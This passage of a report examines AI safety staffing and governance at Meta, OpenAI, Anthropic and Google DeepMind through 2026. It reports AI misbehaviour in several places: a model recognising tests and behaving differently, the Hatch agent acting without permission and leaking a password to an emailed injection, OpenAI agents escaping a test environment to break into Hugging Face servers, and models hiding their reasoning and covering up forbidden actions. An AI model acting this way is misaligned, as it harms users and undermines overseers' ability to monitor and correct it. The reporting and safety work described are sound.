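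But Meta needed fewer people than the length of the reports suggests. Many of the results come from public benchmarks, which one engineer can run with little help, and outsiders did part of the work. Apollo Research tested the model for signs of misalignment, and an external team looked for ways around its safeguards. Meta also used a test that the University of Maryland developed with Scale AI, as described in the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*.

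Public benchmarks can give unreliable results because a model may recognise them as tests. Muse Spark's output mentioned a suspicion that it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, but in only 2.0% of samples from Meta's private ones. Apollo found the highest rate of test awareness it had seen in any model. Meta's staff then checked 20 evaluations and found evidence that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of them. A company that wants trustworthy results therefore has to pay people to keep writing tests that the model has never seen.

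Because Meta did not release Muse Spark's weights, its staff skipped tests of what an attacker could do by retraining the model. They also put off a full assessment of new kinds of biological weapon until a wider release called for one. Meta promised further reports if it released Muse Spark in substantially different ways. By September 2026 it had launched a new family of open models, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026), so the tests its staff had skipped or put off had become relevant again.

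The chief AI officer, Wang, and the director of alignment and risk, probably Yue, decided the risk levels. They consulted legal, policy, risk and compliance staff. Wang also runs the organisation that builds the models and needs to release them, so he is judging the work of his own laboratory. This is a weakness even though he appears to take the danger seriously. In November 2026 he warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself without limits (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

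### The Virtue AI hires and the Hatch agent

In May 2026 The Information reported that Meta was developing Hatch, a consumer version of OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a person's accounts. Meta had anticipated this kind of product in its agent tests. In February OpenClaw had deleted the entire inbox of Yue, a member of Meta's safety staff, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Reportedly Building OpenClaw-Like Agent Called ‘Hatch’*.

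In June Meta hired three founders of Virtue AI, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, along with other staff. The start-up made tools for attacking AI systems automatically and for blocking unsafe behaviour while the systems run. An internal memo described keeping Meta's AI products and increasingly capable agents safe as "foundational", according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Meta did not disclose the terms.

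The founders did not all join one safety team. According to Axios, Li and Song reported to Nat Friedman, an executive at Superintelligence Labs, and Koyejo reported to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR. Song's job, vice-president of AI research, was also broader than safety. In *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, Hale (2026) reported Song's view that agents should be economically valuable. A strict count of safety staff might therefore have included Li and left out Song.

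Over the summer, Meta employees testing the company's Hatch AI agent recorded several actions it took without permission. It changed the password on one tester's health-tracking account and sent an email that it had been told to show the user first. It also moved a tester's travel points to a hotel account instead of booking a room, and steered another tester to a scam website. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, got it to reveal a password just by emailing an account it could read. These details come from The Information's reporting, as summarised by Drecksler (2026) in *Meta's internal testing of its unreleased Hatch AI agent*.

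Meta then added a safety layer that pauses the agent and asks for the user's approval before it sends an email, opens a browser or connects to a network. A source told The Information that all the incidents happened before this change. The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Won’t Go Rogue* described an extensive effort to make the product safe.

The testing worked, because staff found the faults before the public could. Adding an approval step is a sensible fix, though people who see the same request many times a day tend to approve it without reading it. Work on Hatch is mostly product safety, and Meta could put a large effort into one agent while doing very little technical safety research.

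On 2 October 2026 Meta confirmed that it was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," its spokesman Andy Stone told Semafor for the original report, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026). Stone blamed clashing work styles and said that Superintelligence Labs remained focused on AI safety, alignment and frontier risk. Semafor reported that the employees had stayed four months. The South Korean outlet iNews24 reported about three months in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속"* (전, 2026), which fits better with a hiring in late June.

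Meta's explanation is plausible. Teams from start-ups often fit badly into large companies, and Meta had split this one between two bosses. Critics can fairly reply that Meta hired respected safety specialists because its agents needed protection, and that dismissing them about three months later makes it harder to recruit others. Other researchers will have noticed the dismissals, because Song is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Virtue AI had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US standards agency NIST.

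Stone's assurance that safety work continues is believable in a limited sense, because Yue's team was there before the Virtue AI staff arrived. Meta has not said whether it filled the empty posts, so it is unclear whether fewer people now do that work.

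## OpenAI: a large safety staff, repeatedly reorganised

OpenAI has also moved its safety work between groups, and its staff have objected far more publicly than Meta's. Since 2023 it has set up and closed three teams on long-term AI risks, and in July 2026 it put its other safety teams under a research executive. Yet it probably employs more safety staff now (about 200, by Olson's estimate) than in 2023, because the whole company has grown so fast.

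### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power, which Lawfare called "not a trivial commitment" for a company whose main expense is computing.

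The promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date", spread over four years, so the team's share of OpenAI's total computing power would shrink as it secured more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and another 900 by 2027, the pledge would have come to 2% of the total.

Leike said in a 2023 interview that the Superalignment team had about 20 people, or 2.6% of the 770 employees OpenAI had late that year. Most of the company's other safety work was product safety. Dave Willner, the head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023, and OpenAI gave up looking for a successor. By December it had replaced the trust and safety division with three teams, according to TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing current models safely, Preparedness assessed the dangers of new ones, and Superalignment kept its original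 task.

Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. According to Fortune (2024), Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time. He also said his team had been "struggling for compute". Fortune's sources said soon afterwards that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%.

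Sutskever, by contrast, said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. He also had reasons to go that had little to do with staffing, because he had helped to remove Sam Altman as chief executive for five days in November 2023. The case that OpenAI gave the team too few resources therefore rests mainly on Leike and on people who spoke to Fortune anonymously. It is still fairly strong, because Leike ran the team and knew what it had asked for.

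### The estimate that half had left

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He thought about 16 remained. Fortune (2024) named Sutskever, Leike and eight others who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. If all ten were among Kokotajlo's 30, they account for most of the drop of about 14.

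The estimate has weaknesses. Kokotajlo had left in April, so he relied partly on what former colleagues told him. He was also not neutral, having quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly when AGI arrived. His readiness to give up shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth to avoid signing a non-disparagement agreement does suggest he was sincere. His figures cover only one kind of safety staff, so they don't mean that OpenAI lost half of all its safety staff.

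Some of the 14 who left OpenAI stayed in the field. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic to work on alignment. Schulman said that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research and that he was not leaving for lack of support.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team advised OpenAI on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but that Brundage did not say where the other members would go.

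Brundage said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. He also disagreed with Altman about China, and argued that treating AI as a contest with one winner made companies more likely to cut corners on safety. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him, resigned a few weeks later after almost three and a half years. She told colleagues that she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year", a phrase Futurism used as its headline.

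Steven Adler, another safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left, and blamed the race between AI companies more than OpenAI itself. Fortune (2025) reported his view that the race was a very risky gamble. He thought even a company that wanted to be careful would feel pressure to speed up when others cut corners.

OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team in autumn 2024 under Joshua Achiam. According to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026), it closed the team in February 2026, gave the members other jobs and made Achiam "chief futurist". The company described this as the kind of routine reorganisation that happens in a fast-moving business. Mission Alignment was a smaller commitment than Superalignment, though some accounts treat it as the successor. OpenAI never promised Mission Alignment a fifth of its computing power, as it had promised Superalignment, and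 part of the newer team's job was to explain the company's mission to staff and the public.

| Team | Period | Where the work or staff went |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Other research groups |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Economists to the chief economist, the rest to other jobs |
| Mission Alignment | Autumn 2024 to February 2026 | Other jobs |
| Preparedness | Late 2023 onwards | Split by subject in July 2026, though OpenAI says the team still exists |
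| Safety Systems | Late 2023 onwards | Under the head of research and safety since July 2026 |

### One executive for research and safety

In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, until then head of alignment and a vice-president of research. She became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head and reported to Glaese, according to Zeff's WIRED article, *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (2026).

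Chen explained the reorganisation by saying that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made its safety work harder to coordinate. He also wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. That week OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, which it said misbehaved in more worrying ways than earlier models.

Critics of the merger worry that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a model than one that reports separately. But a team that sees a model early can suggest changes while they are still easy to make. If it first sees the model two weeks before launch, it has little choice but to approve it or start a dispute.

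### The dispute over Preparedness

The Preparedness team mattered more than most, because its job was to decide whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, but its leadership changed repeatedly. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in 2024. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI with any real power. His successor stepped down in 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team, and he held the job for about five months.

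In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this in a reply quoted by Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Jain. Engadget understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer headed the team.

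The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both describe senior staff dividing the work by subject, as TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted in an update. Nobody seems to have lost their job, so a headcount would not have changed. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to study the effects of self-improving AI.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. One was a "streamlining process" before its planned share offering, at a time when Altman was telling staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. The other, from its president, Greg Brockman, was "deeper integration" between research, safety, security and model development, according to CTech, an Israeli business site. Brockman's reason is the better argument for the new structure, because streamlining is an odd justification for changing a team that apparently kept all its staff.

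The timing made the report more damaging. Earlier in July, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In early August, it slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a threshold the company called critical. OpenAI could therefore still find a dangerous capability and act on it within weeks of the change, whoever made the decision.

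### What exists now

Chen is in charge of research, Glaese runs research and safety under him, and Jain runs the safety teams under Glaese. OpenAI called Jain its interim head of safety systems in July and its "head of safety" in August, so the appointment may have become permanent. The people responsible for risks from hacking, biology and chemistry, and self-improving AI work under her. Glaese was already in charge of alignment research and is now responsible for nearly all the technical safety research and the dangerous-capability evaluations.

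OpenAI also created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise the board on critical safety decisions, and later turned it into a board committee that could delay a launch. It is the only formal check outside the research organisation, and it relies on staff for its information.

### Three dismissals and a resignation

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals. OpenAI said the three had handled sensitive information outside its established procedures and had broken the trust its work required.

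The three replied on 8 October with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Balesni wrote that he believed the company had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). The three feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak freely. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promises to let outside safety monitors into the company and to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models.

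OpenAI answered the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quoted the company's claim that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. OpenAI did not say what the information was.

Korbak, who gave the most detail, said OpenAI had told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said that talking to it was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

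Both accounts could be true. Someone can have the job of talking to outside investigators and still send them a document without the required approval. Whether the dismissal was fair depends on what the document contained. Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, made this point in a post translated by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal technical secrets, but said the type of information mattered a great deal in judging such a damaging step.

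OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, for an alleged leak. By his own account, which Mowshowitz covered in *OpenAI #8*, he had checked a safety planning document for anything sensitive before sharing it with outside researchers for feedback. Both disputes involved people who thought they had removed anything sensitive from a document before sharing it, which suggests that OpenAI's secrecy rules are either stricter or less clear than its researchers think. Two disputes in two and a half years don't prove that the company uses those rules against critics.

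Losing three of about 200 people barely changes the headcount. The loss still matters because two of the three dealt with outsiders who check on OpenAI, and colleagues in such jobs now have reason to share less.

David Robinson's resignation became public on 3 October, a day after the Journal's report. TechCrunch did not report any connection between his resignation and the dismissals, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Its competitor clause allows the company to relax its safeguards if rivals release dangerous models without them.

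In his essay for The Atlantic, Robinson argued that OpenAI's problem was its culture and that new rules alone would not fix it. OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were getting bigger as the systems became more capable, and he pointed to the Hugging Face break-in. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he also thought that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices.

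Chen's July memo supports part of this, since he also wrote that release cycles had shortened and safety had become harder to coordinate. 爱范儿 reported that some readers were less impressed and suggested that anyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how much of its stock they hold. That would be useful to know, but it doesn't affect whether Robinson is right about the culture.

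### Why people left

| Kind of departure | People |
| --- | --- |
| Over principle | Kokotajlo (April 2024), Leike (May 2024), Brundage and Campbell (late 2024), Adler (announced January 2025), Robinson (October 2026) |
| Dismissed | Aschenbrenner (April 2024), Korbak, Wang and Balesni (October 2026) |
| To a rival or a new AI company | Leike and Schulman (Anthropic), Sutskever (his own company, Safe Superintelligence), Lilian Weng (Thinking Machines Lab) |
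| Other reasons, or none made public | Achiam, Heidecke and Sandhini Agarwal (July 2026), Chloé Bakalar (August 2026) |

Leike appears twice because he left over principle and then joined a rival. Weng ran Safety Systems before Heidecke. Agarwal had led safety teams, and Bakalar was head of ethics for less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

The four departures of summer 2026 are weak evidence about safety, because senior people were leaving from across the company. Fortune (2026) reported that three executives, including the head of the video app Sora, announced their exits in April and that the head of enterprise sales left in June. Business Insider counted twelve executives gone by mid-August, according to TNW. The protests are stronger evidence, because departing sales staff seldom publish essays accusing the company of carelessness.

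### Whether safety kept up with growth

Olson's figure is the only estimate of OpenAI's total safety staff. The older counts cover only people working on the long-term risks of AI, so comparing them with Olson's figure would not show how the total has grown.

| Date | Safety staff counted | All employees | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | About 20, Superalignment only | 770 | 2.6% |
| Before the 2024 departures | About 30, all AGI safety | About 770 | 3.9% |
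| March 2026 | About 200, "safety" undefined | About 4,500 | 4.4% |

OpenAI's workforce grew almost sixfold between late 2023 and March 2026. To keep 3.9% of its employees on AGI safety, it would have needed about 175 people in that work in 2026. Olson's 200 could include that many only if almost everyone she counted did long-term research, which is unlikely because OpenAI has a large product to protect. If the number had stayed at Kokotajlo's 16, the share would have fallen to 0.4%. The actual share is probably between 0.4% and 3.9%. OpenAI named eight safety sub-teams and projects to the Future of Life Institute in July 2026, and 16 people would be few to staff them all.

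OpenAI's safety staff has probably grown a good deal, while the part of it working on long-term risk has probably shrunk as a share of the company. That share is a poor measure, though, because OpenAI is hiring so many salespeople.

### Running down safety or spreading it out

Critics see a familiar corporate cycle. In 2024 Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described how a company sets up an idealistic team and gradually cuts its funding, and the team's members protest publicly. The company then dissolves the team in a reorganisation and says that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Superalignment fits this pattern closely, at least if Leike was right about its computing power. AGI Readiness fits less well, because OpenAI closed it when its leader chose to leave.

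OpenAI's defenders can attribute some of the reorganisations to the company's growth. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was one of its longest-serving employees. He joined when it had about 400 staff, so even if nobody had ever left, fewer than one employee in ten would have been there longer. A company changing that quickly will reorganise often, and will disband some safety teams along with others. Having a central safety team can also let managers pass warnings on and then forget them.

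Other evidence suggests that OpenAI is not cutting back on safety. It hired Scandinaro from Anthropic, which competes hard for such people. Altman said in August that OpenAI had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and to new systems for monitoring its models (quoted by Mowshowitz). He gave no amount, and the company's earlier promise about computing power is a reason for caution. But the safety share of OpenAI's publications was already rising before August.

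The teams that disappeared did not work directly on product launches. Superalignment studied models that did not exist yet, AGI Readiness judged whether the company was prepared, and Mission Alignment had no product to look after. Safety Systems, which every launch needs, has existed throughout. OpenAI seems to have protected safety work that helps it release models and to have been much less patient with work that might give it reason to delay them. The same pattern would appear if, as OpenAI says, it moved researchers closer to the models and kept their projects going.

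The August slowdown is the best test so far of whether OpenAI still takes safety seriously, because a company that had given up on safety would not have slowed a model before a share offering. OpenAI has not said who made the decision. If Glaese or Jain did, then safety staff inside the research organisation can still stop a model. If Altman or the board overruled the researchers, the critics of the merger are at least partly right.

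## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: many safety teams, no published total

Anthropic and Google DeepMind each divide their safety work among several teams, and neither gave the Future of Life Institute a headcount. Olson's rough estimate puts their combined safety staff at about 170 in March 2026, but her figures do not show how many worked at each company. It is easier to find out what the teams do and how much say they have over a release.

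### Anthropic's teams

*Research*, a directory on Anthropic's website, listed seven research teams at the start of December 2026. Three of them do mostly technical safety research or dangerous-capability evaluation. Safeguards, the team that handles product safety, was not among the seven.

| Team | Main work | Posts in the directory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment | Training and testing Claude to be honest and harmless | 50 |
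| Interpretability | Explaining how models work internally | 35 |
| Frontier Red Team | Testing models for dangerous abilities | 39 |
| Societal Impacts | Studying how AI affects people | 30 |
| Safeguards | Filtering, monitoring and responding to misuse | Not listed |

Alignment, interpretability and the Frontier Red Team account for 124 of the directory's 232 posts, or 53%, though publication counts are a poor guide to headcount.

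In late 2025, when Anthropic had a little over 2,000 employees, press profiles put its Frontier Red Team at about 15 people and its Societal Impacts team at nine. The red team would have needed about 40 people in September 2026 to keep the same share of the workforce. This report has no comparable figures for alignment or Safeguards, which are probably the two largest safety groups, so any total for Anthropic is a guess.

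Some of the work is also hard to classify. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes a team that develops training methods and tests how Claude behaves in many situations, but also designs the assistant's personality. A pleasant and honest personality makes Claude safer and helps to sell it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, the red team's work includes building defences against new threats and turning its findings into evidence for officials.

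Safeguards probably needs the widest mix of staff. In an October 2024 entry in the change log of its Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's safety framework), Anthropic (2026) described four planned layers of protection against misuse: controlling who gets which kind of access, filtering requests and answers in real time, searching past conversations for misuse, and quickly patching newly discovered jailbreaks. Engineers have to keep retraining the filters, and human reviewers handle the difficult cases. Anyone counting safety staff would have to decide whether those reviewers are closer to safety engineers or to content moderators.

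Automation may soon make headcounts less informative for this kind of work. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks as effectively as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic announced in October that it had reached the goal early, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, and the comparison covered only filters for biological weapons. Still, a small team with such a system could do a search that once took hundreds of people.

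### A resignation and a change of direction

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. In his published farewell letter, he warned that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other crises, and wrote that he had seen how hard it was, including at Anthropic, to let values govern actions. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) covered his resignation and departures from OpenAI in the same week.

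Sharma's letter is weaker evidence against Anthropic than Leike's was against OpenAI. Leike named a specific shortage of computing power, while Sharma described general pressure and did not accuse the company of cutting his team.

The interpretability team itself made a larger change. Its long-term aim had been to take models apart and explain fully how the pieces produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the previous year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

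He gave practical reasons. Safety staff often check a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI had found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor. Claude had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what it had been "thinking". Lindsey's team now works on tools that look for such problems inside the model. Anthropic already monitors its models with some of them, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

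Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In the December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and seven co-authors described a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions the team could measure.

Neither change necessarily reduced the number of safety staff, and catching a model that hides its intentions is still technical safety research. Anthropic's change differs from OpenAI's closure of Superalignment because the interpretability team still exists and its members gave technical reasons for the new priorities. But fewer people at either company now work towards a complete explanation of how models think. That could prove a mistake if more capable models learn to evade partial methods, though Lindsey's team has found a complete explanation very hard to reach.

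### Google DeepMind's teams

Google DeepMind's main group for long-term risks is its AGI Safety and Alignment team. In August 2024, Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan, who led parts of the company's safety work, described the team's work. One part of the team studied alignment, including interpretability and ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Another ran dangerous-capability evaluations and worked on the company's Frontier Safety Framework.

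They also reported that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, which made it about 1.9 times as large as at the start of 2023. The percentages do not give its actual size. Eight people signed the interpretability post, so if all of them worked on that sub-team, it had at least eight members in late 2025.

That growth comes to about 47% a year. Google DeepMind as a whole grew by about 50% a year between September 2023 and September 2025, partly because Google moved other teams into it. The AGI safety team therefore seems to have grown about as fast as the company, unlike the part of OpenAI that worked on similar risks. But the two periods overlap only partly, and the team's figures stop in August 2024, so its growth since then could be quite different.

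Other staff work on the safety of current products. In 2024 a sister team called Gemini Safety trained the released models to behave safely, and another studied how a model should treat people with conflicting values.

Google DeepMind also has responsibility staff who test models to inform release decisions. In its reports on Gemini models, Google describes "assurance evaluations" by testers outside the team that builds the model. The testers give developers only the general findings and keep the questions secret so that developers can't train the model to pass.

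The results go to internal review bodies, two of which the company described in April 2025. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, checks projects against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, considers extreme risks from very capable systems. Under the Frontier Safety Framework, staff may also take a plan for a risky model to a council that covers all of Google.

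### A researcher's attempt to change a decision

Alex Turner, a research scientist, left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026 over a contract with the Pentagon. His essay in the newsletter Transformer, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, describes in detail what happened when he tried to influence the company.

The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, which Turner understood to include autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. He sent a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight mechanisms to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior staff reviewed it, but Turner never heard back from senior staff. Google signed a few weeks later, and Turner learned of the deal from a group chat.

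Turner rejected the argument that principled staff should stay at a company to steer it. He asked when they would ever win a binding condition if they could not win one in so clear a case. He wanted binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that a company cannot quietly dissolve and, eventually, laws.

Fortune (2026) reported that more than 600 Google employees also signed an open letter against the deal, and that the union representing DeepMind workers sought to end military use of Google's AI. Turner had also urged Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to threaten to resign. In August, Turner added a note to a longer version of his account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), saying that Dean had since left Google, though no public information connected Dean's departure to the deal.

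Some published responses to the essay were sympathetic. One reader of *Why I left Google DeepMind*, who had worked at Google from 2013 to 2017, thought the way the company was organised made the outcome predictable. A commentator in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* called the story a cautionary tale, because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that its technology would not be used for military purposes.

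The essay is stronger evidence about influence than about staffing. Turner did not accuse the company of skipping safety tests or cutting his colleagues' jobs, and a dangerous-capability evaluation could not have settled whether Google should sell to the Pentagon. The essay also gives only his side, and the policy staff may have had reasons he never heard. But even with direct access to the chief executive and expert support for his proposal, he could not get a considered answer.

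Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and the government responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic's leaders took roughly the position that Turner wanted Google's leaders to take. The two companies' executives made different choices, and a larger safety team at Google DeepMind would probably not have changed the result.

### Who can delay a release

Anthropic has said more clearly who decides whether to release a model. Rohan Sharma's Fortune commentary *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) describes the process, drawing on the company's registration for its share offering and its Responsible Scaling Policy. Before each release, the Frontier Red Team analyses whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic may then delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. The chief executive and the Responsible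 Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether the risk assessment and release plan are good enough.

They cannot decide alone in one case, when Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because other companies' models already create the same danger. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then both explicitly approve the assessment. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and it approves the reviewers. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined the trust in July, according to Anthropic (2026).

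Shareholders cannot easily enforce the trust's rules, which makes it a weaker check. To sue over the trust agreement, outside investors must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. Rohan Sharma asked who would resolve a disagreement between managers, the board and the trust, and whether the power to delay would survive a missed revenue target.

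Anthropic partly answered his last question a month later. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company was preparing to sell shares at the time, which made delay especially unwelcome. But Amodei supported the pause himself, so it doesn't show whether safety staff or the trust could stop a release that he wanted.

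Google DeepMind's process is harder to follow from outside. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found it unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of executives. They recommended clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. Executives lead both councils that the company described in 2025, so neither would be independent of management even if it had the power to stop a model.

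| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who makes the final judgement | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear, though councils led by executives review the plans |
| Extra approval | Board and trust, if the argument relies on rivals' risks | No separate body with a public mission |
| Tests | Cyberattack analysis before each release, and regular risk reports | Evaluations against the framework's danger thresholds, and assurance evaluations |

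Executives also make the final decisions at OpenAI, where the institute asked the company to remove its leaders' ability to override an internal safety advisory group. Anthropic's advantage is that outsiders know which officials are responsible, but that matters only if people hold those officials to account. The company has already weakened its original promise to pause when its safeguards fall behind.

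Required tests connect staff to decisions more directly, because somebody has to run them before a launch. Anthropic's early record suggests that its evaluators were stretched. In the first year of the policy, they finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic considered the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush.

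By February 2026 Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out, from its evaluations, that a model had crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, and its judgements were more subjective than it wanted. It promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Writing such a report takes more staff time than checking a score against a limit.

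At Google DeepMind, evaluators check models against thresholds called critical capability levels. If a model reaches one, staff must argue before a public launch that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company's updated framework also covers manipulation, misaligned behaviour and models that only its employees use, and each addition means more work for evaluators. The institute's reviewers still wanted thresholds that outsiders could measure.

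### Whether outside evaluators add capacity

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company wanted outsiders to hold it accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

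Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can make them remove material in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

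Those six people outnumber the four safety staff xAI declared in 2025, but they did not all work at Anthropic full-time, at least at first. METR's initial project there took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a year's work for one person, far less than the company's own safety effort.

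METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3 times. If the estimate is right, safety staff have about half as long to study each increase in capability, and Anthropic would need more of them or much better tools to keep up.

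METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could not check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

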